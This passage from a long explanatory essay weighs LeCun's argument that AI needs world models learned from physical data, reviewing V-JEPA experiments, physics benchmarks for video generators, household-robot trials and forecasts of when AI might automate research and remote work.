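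The proofs by Richens and colleagues support LeCun's claim that an agent needs a world model, but they don't show that it must learn one from video. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against his description of LLMs, since the best models mastered unfamiliar games. Zeng and colleagues also had LLMs write programs that amount to world models of the kind LeCun wants. He could reply that games on a grid have exact states, unlike physical settings such as a kitchen. That would limit his objection to the physical world, where it is strongest.

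### A four-year-old's data

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument, made at a conference in Paris in July 2026, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The comparison rests on a rough calculation of how much data each takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes have reached the child's brain. An LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each takes in 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

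One objection is that most of what the eye sends is nearly identical to what it sent a moment before. If only 1% is new, the child has taken in about 10¹² bytes, roughly an eightieth of the LLM's text. But a learner needs some redundancy, because if no part of the data predicted any other, there would be no patterns to learn. The byte counts are therefore weak evidence either way. People born blind receive no visual data and still learn a great deal about what animals look like.

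LeCun's own programme gives another reason to doubt that the quantity of data is what matters. Meta trained its model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and it still does far worse than people on a difficult test of everyday physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that watching may not be enough. LeCun's example of how infants learn about gravity also involves more than watching. He says that at about eight months they "do the experiment" by throwing toys from their high chairs and seeing them fall.

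### The phone on the table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave an example of something he thought could never be learned from text. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, such as a phone, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a hypothetical GPT-5000 would never learn it.

That prediction was wrong. Within about a year, chatbots could say that the phone would move with the table. Writers seldom state this, but they imply it when they describe somebody bumping a table and spilling the drinks, or leaving a bag on a train and losing it. LeCun had underestimated how much a model can infer from such passages, much as Bender and Koller had with arithmetic.

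People have discussed this exact question so often online that a correct answer is no longer good evidence. Variations are more informative, such as asking what happens if someone jerks the table. Pushing a table without toppling the vase on it is also a different task from saying that the vase will move with the table, because it requires continuous predictions about that particular table and vase. LeCun wants his models to make such predictions.

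### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the version for video. Training repeats five steps:

1. The software cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are the representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the lists for the hidden blocks.
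4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the target lists.
5. The software adjusts the encoder and predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the copy. The bars with a small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, counted only for the hidden blocks. If the target for a block is (3, 1) and the prediction is (2.5, 1.5), the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

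The representation may collapse. If the encoder produced (0, 0) for every block, whatever the video showed, the predictor could always be right. The loss would be zero, but the representation would be useless. A network that predicts pixels can't reach zero loss this way, because the pixels are fixed.

V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse in two ways. First, the stop-gradient ("sg") treats the target as fixed, so training can't reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. Second, the copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. For example, the copy might keep 99.9% of its old weights at each step and take 0.1% from the encoder, so the targets change slowly. Collapse is still possible in principle, because a constant output would have a loss of zero, but together these two measures prevent it in practice.

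The network learns which details to drop, and it may drop some that matter later. A hairline crack in a glass is about as hard to predict as the movement of a leaf, but a robot about to pick up the glass needs to detect the crack.

### Planning with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learns from ordinary video what tends to follow what, which is the first level of Pearl's hierarchy. Planning also requires predicting the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm controlled remotely by people. Seven numbers describe each action: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for its grip. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the action, the arm's position and the frames so far. The recordings included failed attempts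 and had no labels for what the arm was meant to be doing.

The robot's goal is a photograph of the result people want. The software draws 800 random actions, predicts the outcome of each, and measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal in the encoder's representation. It refines its choice ten times by drawing new actions close to the best ones. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes another picture and starts again. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan.

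Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
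| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results support LeCun's view that watching video can replace much of the practice a robot would otherwise need, but they are rather noisy. V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, so its success must depend heavily on how the researchers set up each task.

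Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia, as the world model. It took four minutes to plan each action and never succeeded in placing an object. This fits LeCun's claim that predicting every detail is wasteful. However, the researchers had to adapt Cosmos to the task themselves, and they used it to evaluate only 80 actions in each round.

V-JEPA 2 also had a lot of help from people. For picking and placing, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. Longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. If one step needs 800 candidates, an equally thorough search over five steps would need 800⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁴.

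### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them events that seem impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. Infants tend to look longer at these than at ordinary events. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to the first V-JEPA. They measured its surprise as the difference between its prediction and the representation of what happened. For each pair of videos, they counted V-JEPA as correct if its surprise was higher for the impossible event, so guessing would score 50%.

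V-JEPA scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, and 66% and 62% on two others. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL and a model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks. On a private set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA matched or beat people on every property tested. Even a version trained on just 128 hours of video scored above chance. V-JEPA had no body and no built-in concept of an object, so neither is necessary for this much physical knowledge.

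V-JEPA's performance was uneven, though. A smaller version was significantly better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had vanished, but not at detecting that one had passed through another. The comparison with LLMs is also imperfect, because the LLMs had to answer a question in words, while the researchers scored V-JEPA directly from its prediction errors. Garrido and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out LLMs or pixel predictors learning intuitive physics.

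The high score on IntPhys did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic lighting and backgrounds, moving cameras, and objects that stay hidden for longer. It includes four videos of each scene, so that the same outcome is possible in one and impossible in another. For instance, a ball can roll straight on if its path is clear, but not if a brick is in the way.

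| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |

The human scores are majority votes among three people. If the three made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 89% of the time for the majority to score 96.4%, which is still far better than any of the models. Memory may explain part of the gap, since some of the models can process only 16 frames at once and may lose track of an object that stays hidden for long. Better memory greatly improved scores on ARC-AGI-3, and it might help here too.

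All the models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Somewhat newer LLMs have mixed results on other kinds of physics questions. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 scored 70% on questions about levers and centres of mass, while the weakest models did no better than guessing. *WorldBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.7% on its questions about short videos, only slightly above chance.

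*PhysMent* (2026) let LLMs investigate physics problems with a simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% as it was allowed more rounds with the simulator, while GPT-5.5's accuracy peaked at 51.4% with a limit of five rounds. Gemini's improvement suggests that LLMs fail some physics questions because they have no chance to experiment.

### Video generators as world models

If LeCun is right about pixel prediction, video generators should produce scenes that look real but break the laws of physics. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* with Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed experiments. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a line of falling dominoes. Each generator receives either the last frame before the action or the three seconds of video leading up to it, and must produce the next five seconds. The best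 of the first models tested scored 29.5%, and a model's score had little to do with how realistic its videos looked.

The score measures where, when and how much things move, and how closely the pixels match. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100% means that a video matches the first film as closely as the second film does, so it does not represent human performance. A video can lose points for showing a different but physically possible course of events.

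Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that 69 of the test's 198 scored videos came with unclear instructions and 59 contained movements unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these faults and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. For example, if a generated video's movements overlap with the real ones by 0.3 and the two real films overlap by 0.6, that part of the score is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

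On the corrected test, six generators scored between 25% and 35%. With the old instructions, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6% in October 2025 but 15.7% in April 2026, so the later version was much worse than the one OpenAI launched. Clearer instructions raised the later version's score to 26.5%, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. Such scores measure a particular product on a particular date, so they are poor evidence about what video prediction can achieve in principle.

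More recent scores are higher. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) includes these results for Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which comes in a small version (Nano) and a large one (Super).

| | Given one frame | Given a video clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7% | 48.0% |
| Nano with a JEPA forecast | 43.6% | 49.5% |
| Nano with a JEPA forecast, best of ten attempts | 45.8% | 52.1% |

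In the last two rows, the researchers gave the small generator a JEPA's forecast of what would happen next and trained it to improve on that forecast while it produced the video. This added less than half a percent to the generator's size and raised its score above that of a model four times as large. All the generators still fall far short of the standard set by a second film, but the result is good evidence that a JEPA's predictions contain physical information that a generator can use.

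Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, found something similar. They had a generator make 16 versions of each video and kept the one that V-JEPA 2 predicted most accurately. This raised Sora 2's score on the original Physics-IQ from 42.3% to 46.4%. When the multimodal LLM Qwen3-VL chose the video instead, the score barely changed. With a different generator, and with V-JEPA 2 also steering the videos during generation, the team won a Physics-IQ competition with 62.6%. The generators could evidently produce more accurate videos than they usually did, so they had captured some physics, and part of their problem was selection.

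However, the two methods use JEPA in opposite ways. Yuan and colleagues prefer the video that best fits V-JEPA 2's predictions. The best-of-ten method in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* keeps the attempt whose internal forecast has moved furthest from the original forecast. A forecast made from a single frame may be so vague that a good video has to depart from it. Agreement with a JEPA is therefore not, on its own, a reliable measure of correct physics.

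### AMI Labs

In November 2025, LeCun told Meta that he was leaving after 12 years. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina. Annelies Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, based on an interview with LeCun, lists the company's intended applications as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. Gamble argues that in factories, power grids and transport networks, text is often only an interface to the work. If so, better world models could matter for a large part of the economy even if LLMs did most desk work.

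The investment shows confidence in LeCun, but it isn't evidence that his approach will work at this scale. V-JEPA 2 has moved cups and boxes on a table, one short movement at a time, towards goals that people photographed in advance. To run a factory, a system would have to set its own intermediate goals and plan hours ahead. LeCun thinks this will take a hierarchy of models, in which the lower levels predict the next moments in detail and the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. In the robot experiments, people did the higher level's work by choosing the photographs of intermediate goals.

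If a JEPA ran a chemical plant well, that would not prove that LLMs had been a dead end, either, because a multimodal LLM trained on the same sensor readings might do just as well. To test LeCun's stronger claim, researchers would have to give both systems the same data and compare how often their plans worked in the same unfamiliar plant.

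## Robots doing housework

LeCun's objection to language models is strongest for the physical world. Housework is a good test of it because every home is different and homes cannot be rebuilt to suit a robot. Housework is also a familiar example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was far easier for computers to match adults at draughts than to match one-year-olds at perceiving and moving. LeCun argued similarly in 2026 that no car learns to drive in a few hours, as a teenager does, and that no domestic robot can match a ten-year-old at an unfamiliar chore.

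### Why easy things might be hard

The usual explanation is evolutionary. According to *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an essay by the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, our ancestors rarely did calculus but handled objects every day. Human brains are therefore well tuned to physical work, so people don't notice how difficult it is. The essay's other explanation is that text on the web contains very little about physical skill. People don't post instructions on how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because everyone knows how and partly because nobody can put it into words.

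Evolution may explain why people underestimate these skills, but it doesn't show that a machine can't learn them from examples. If the problem is missing data, robots should improve as developers record more physical work. Vision also once seemed easy for a child but out of reach for a machine. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

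*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that there is no general rule to explain, that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. That is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which tasks will stay hard. Robots may still be bad at housework, but measuring how bad requires testing them on it.

### From pictures and words to movements

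Many of the leading robots use a vision-language-action model. Its developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text, for example by answering questions about photographs. They then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control. For each moment in a recording, the network receives the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and learns to predict the movements that the person made next. Training makes the average of

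log π(a | o, g)

as large as possible, where o is the images and joint positions, g is the instruction, a is the next short sequence of movements, and π is the probability that the network gives to those movements. LLMs learn to predict text in much the same way.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model of this kind from Physical Intelligence. It controls a wheeled robot with two arms by setting 18 or 19 numbers 50 times a second, including the angle of each joint, the grip of each hand and the speed of the base. The model works in two stages, which the paper expresses as

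π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g)

where s is a smaller task that the model writes out in words. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom" and a view of the room, it might produce "pick up the pillow". It then generates the movements from the smaller task alone. A person can therefore take over the planning by telling the robot which small task to do next.

Part of the network produces the movements by starting with random numbers and refining them in ten steps, much as a diffusion model produces a picture. This lets it learn from people who do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average movement would knock the cup over.

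Robots can also learn from practice. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning to make a robot faster and more successful at particular tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes its general-purpose successor, which learned partly from recordings of those practice sessions, including failures. Most of its training examples carry labels for speed, quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot is at work, its operators set the labels to fast, 5 and no mistake. In a test on folding laundry, a version trained with these labels kept improving as the researchers added worse demonstrations, while a version trained without the labels could get worse.

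### Chores in unfamiliar homes

π0.5 trained on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of its training, and the rest came from other robots, laboratories and the web. Black and colleagues then took it to three homes that were not in the data and gave it instructions such as "place the dishes in the sink". The tasks took about two to five minutes, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

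They report that the robot succeeded consistently in every home, but they scored it on the share of steps it completed, so leaving half the dishes on the counter would earn about 50%. It also made mistakes that a ten-year-old wouldn't. It couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm could block its view of the spill it was wiping, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

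A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5 had. Across all their experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot.

One of the new tasks was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The job had too many stages for the robot to do it just by being asked, but it succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the planning stage on these spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements. Ai and colleagues caution that their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are new. Similar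 appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' data.

The largest published test in unfamiliar homes comes from another company, Figure. Its humanoid robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold towels or make a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of trials in 30 such homes. The total was 237 successes in 420 trials, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

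Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention by a person, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the test. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had trained them on the same three chores in other places, so the test doesn't answer LeCun's challenge about a new chore. The reported numbers also come from the company itself.

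Some robots already do paid work with human help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a cleaning business ran without help 92% of the time. At that rate, somebody would have to step in for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. This may be good enough for a laundry with staff on hand, but not for a household where everyone is out at work.

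*Where Autonomy Works*, an independent review by Rivière and Denain (2026), found that robots usually take three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, since a slow robot can work while its owner is out. They estimate that a robot that could both fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open up a large market, even at around $20,000. Of the six household jobs they examined, only laundry folding and tidying were close to real use in February 2026. Cooking was furthest away, because no robot had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta.

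Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and they warn against inferring it from a demonstration. For example, a robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer. Connecting cables inside the case, where a robot has little room and a poor view, is much harder, and no robot had tried the full job. Another Google DeepMind robot took about four times as long as a person to lace a shoe, but nobody had shown whether it could lace a different shoe. The evidence of transfer is better for Physical Intelligence's models, which the company tested on laundry and tidying in unfamiliar homes.

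As of October 2026, robots still needed training for each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets other companies adapt its models. Customers record demonstrations, train the model, try it on a robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. One company took four days to train a robot this way to smooth the edges of some small parts. That is quick for industrial automation, though a ten-year-old could probably learn the job in an afternoon.

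### How much data, and from where?

To measure how the variety of homes in the training data affects performance, Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. They kept the number of different training examples the same for every version. They tested these versions in mock homes that were not in the training data for any of them. Performance generally improved with the number of places, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

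This is good evidence for the missing-data explanation. Once the robot's training data covered about 100 other homes, its difficulty with new homes largely disappeared, at least for four simple chores. Variety seems to matter for new tasks too. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse than the second on short tasks that were not in the training data.

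Recording robots is slow, so companies have turned to recordings of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of video from cameras worn by people, and says the model's performance improves predictably with more data (a scaling law). Figure reports a similar pattern. It says Index, its collection of recorded human behaviour, grows by about 35 minutes every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording at once. At that rate, Index would gain a million hours in less than three weeks.

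Progress can follow a scaling law and still be very slow. Suppose the failure rate halved each time the amount of data grew tenfold. Figure would then need almost 300,000 times as much data to cut Helix 2.5's failure rate from 44% to 1%. LeCun's complaint about efficiency also still applies, because a ten-year-old has been awake for perhaps 50,000 hours, a twentieth of the hours of data Dyna Robotics used.

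### Whether a body must come first

If intelligence has to start from physical interaction, as Spiegel argues, pretraining on text and images should do little for a robot. Two experiments compared networks that had the same training on chores, with and without a particular kind of pretraining. Figure trained a network from scratch on its three chores and compared it with Helix 2.5. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.6 model and an ordinary image-and-text model on the "Robot Olympics", a set of chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. It used less than nine hours of data for most of the chores.

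| Test | Pretraining | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Olympics | Text and images | 0% |
| Robot Olympics | Text, images and robot recordings | 52% |
| Figure's 30 homes | None | 9% |
| Figure's 30 homes | Recordings of human behaviour | 56% |

Pretraining on text and images was not enough for robots to learn hard chores from a few hours of demonstrations. Figure's chores didn't require it, since Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned only from recordings of behaviour, whereas Figure's previous model had started from an image-and-text network. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 new homes as the previous model had in a single home where it had trained, and needed half as much data on the chores themselves.

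Training on text and images does help robots with some parts of housework. When Black and colleagues removed web data from π0.5's later training, its overall performance on chores in mock homes did not change significantly, but it became much worse at picking up kinds of objects that were not in its robot data and at choosing the next small task. Even this version had started from a network trained on images and text, so the experiment probably understates the benefit.

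π0.7 also gets help from an image generator that learned from pictures and videos on the web. The generator draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the robot tries to bring that about. This was critical when the researchers asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having trained it only to do the reverse. LeCun thinks that predicting pixels is a wasteful way to model the world, and V-JEPA 2 plans without drawing pictures, but here the pictures were useful.

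AI training doesn't have to start with a body. Physical Intelligence starts with text and images and adds movement later, the opposite of the order Spiegel recommends. Its robot can load an air fryer in an unfamiliar kitchen, which comes close to a kind of task Spiegel expected such systems to fail at. But a body still has to supply data at some stage, as people's bodies did for Helix 2.5.

### What the remaining gap consists of

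Hardware is part of the bottleneck. Physical Intelligence reached the hardest level in three of the five Robot Olympics categories. The hardest tasks in the other two were physically impossible for its robot, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he set these challenges, and robots beat his test within months.

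An experiment by Ai and colleagues helps to separate the effect of a robot's body from that of the software controlling it. They had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had trained to fold laundry only with smaller arms. Ten experienced human operators then tried the same task by remote control, also for the first time with those arms.

| | Shirts folded successfully | Average share of the task completed |
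|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

Most adults can fold a shirt with their own hands nearly every time. These operators fully understood the task but failed about one time in five, so their failures must have come from clumsy grippers, the lack of touch and unfamiliar controls. The same problems may have caused many of π0.7's failures. The operators would probably have improved with practice, and the study doesn't show whether π0.7 would have improved as much.

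Small weaknesses matter more in long tasks. If a robot put away each toy correctly 96% of the time and could not retry, it would clear 14 toys only 56% of the time. Real robots can often try again, but they need to remember what they have already done. π0.7 receives at most six earlier images from each camera, taken one second apart. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks that last longer than ten minutes. As with ARC-AGI-3, some failures that seem to show poor understanding may be due to limited memory.

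It is less clear how much understanding robots lack. In one of Black and colleagues' experiments, a human expert chose each small task for π0.5, and the robot did slightly worse than when the model chose for itself. This suggests that the difficulty with these chores was carrying out the steps rather than choosing them. The robot did worst when GPT-4 chose the tasks, because general knowledge about kitchens did not make up for a lack of training on what this robot could do.

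*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning separately from physical dexterity. LLMs directed a simple robot, so delicate hand movements didn't affect the result. The best LLM scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The LLMs had most trouble planning routes of several steps and understanding what the people around them needed. Models with extra training in reasoning about physical settings did no better.

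This result is evidence that robots lack more than good hands. It may be out of date, because the test is from October 2025, when no model had come close to mastering ARC-AGI-3, and the models that have since done so might plan a robot's route much better. The two studies are compatible, because putting dishes in a sink takes little planning, while carrying things around a home for other people takes more. A robot butler would need both manual skill and the ability to plan.

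Robots already handle objects reliably where people can control the surroundings. Rivière and Denain describe warehouse robots that pick up items ranging from books to bags of sweets. Roboticists they interviewed put the robots' reliability at over 99%. Robots therefore have the physical skill to handle fragile and irregular objects. Homes are harder because they change constantly and the jobs are longer.

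### The example of driverless taxis

Driving shows that machines can eventually learn a physical skill even when it takes them many years. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry managed about seven. By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. By its own analysis, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. LeCun is right that no car learned this in a few hours, but developers can copy what one car has learned to every other car, so slow learning matters less for a machine than for a teenager. Housework may take longer, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a domestic robot has to pick them up. A taxi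 company can also map a city's streets before starting service, but a robot maker can't map the inside of every customer's cupboards in advance.

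## Whether transformative AI must wait for robots

Driverless taxis took about two decades to develop. If transformative AI needs physical skills, and most of them take that long, it is a long way off. Some forecasters expect it much sooner because they think AI can do the first and hardest part of the work on computers.

### Two forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones, neither of which includes physical work. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers and have no AI. They think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The second is AI that can automate all white-collar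 work, which they give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR put Anthropic's current rate of progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They extrapolate from this in several ways and get dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

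The forecast changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved, and even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it comes mostly from one estimate about one company. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, much of the revision was a mistake.

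Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected much slower progress. His median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all remote work (work that people can do from home), and he gave a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for such work. The chip company Nvidia's revenue would reach that sum in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent average rate, but Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

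He also calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year might buy enough chips for 10²⁶ operations a second, about ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He thought AI would need a lot of computing power because Moravec's paradox applies to desk work too. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research that takes many steps. The forecast doesn't involve robots, so the length of its timeline isn't evidence that AI needs a body.

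Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since shortened his timelines. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median forecast for "full automation" is 2040. He had previously expected machines to do remote work by about 2045, so his forecast has moved by only about five years if "full automation" means remote work, and by more if it includes physical work. Early in 2025, he didn't expect US economic growth to exceed 5% a year until 2055 or later, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

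Erdil has also become more open to a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without many more chips. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration of this sort within a decade. He now gives 10% to 20% over three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Their main disagreement is therefore about feedback within AI research. Erdil is fairly optimistic about robots and expects AI to control them well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

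### From a data centre to a factory

The fast route to transformation starts with AI research and ends with robots building robots. The steps along it need different things.

| Step | Computing | Real-world experiments | Bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | a great deal | none | none |
| Better AI learns to control robots | a great deal | yes, though simulation can replace some | robots, or recordings of people |
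| AI designs robots and factories | yes | to test prototypes | a few, for the tests |
| The first factories go up | some | some | mostly human ones |
| Robots build more robots and factories | yes | some | robots |

The first step needs no body because the experiments run on chips. TasteVal showed that Claude Opus 5.5 can already choose such experiments more efficiently than experts. But chips are scarce, and a million AI researchers sharing one data centre may spend most of their time waiting for results. Erdil gave this as a reason to doubt that research alone could set off an explosion.

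The METR estimate is some evidence against him. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this to refute the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not the claim that a shortage will slow research later. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an explosion will follow.

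Figures from inside the companies are another reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length, in human working time, at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google measured in its own. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. The gap doesn't directly contradict METR, since AI that handles only short tasks could still speed up research if the work contains enough of them. But it makes it less likely that companies will be able to dismiss all their researchers next year.

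### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show

Binder (2026) noted in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August 2026 AI systems were already producing original proofs on long-standing open problems. Bigger results followed that autumn. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof in October. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. The result refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems.

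These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs a body to do original intellectual work, because the systems that produced them never had one.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to such systems, though. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, and OpenAI's proof was in one the day after the models found it. A wrong attempt uses only computing time. Testing whether a robot can repair a boiler requires a boiler, and each attempt takes as long as the physical work does. Mathematical knowledge is also mostly in print, unlike physical skill.

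A great proof may also have no economic effect. One of the refuted assumptions concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The new method reduces the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which alone would save less than 2% of the time on a list of a billion numbers.

The proofs also do not show that AI can do most desk jobs. Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, says his attempts to automate his own job have failed and that current systems are not close to AGI.

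### From better AI to better robots

Binder nevertheless thinks robots will follow quickly once AGI arrives. An AI that can do every remote job can do the work of mechanical engineers and animators, which requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. An AI system with those skills could operate machinery. The machinery already exists, since people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons use them to operate on patients.

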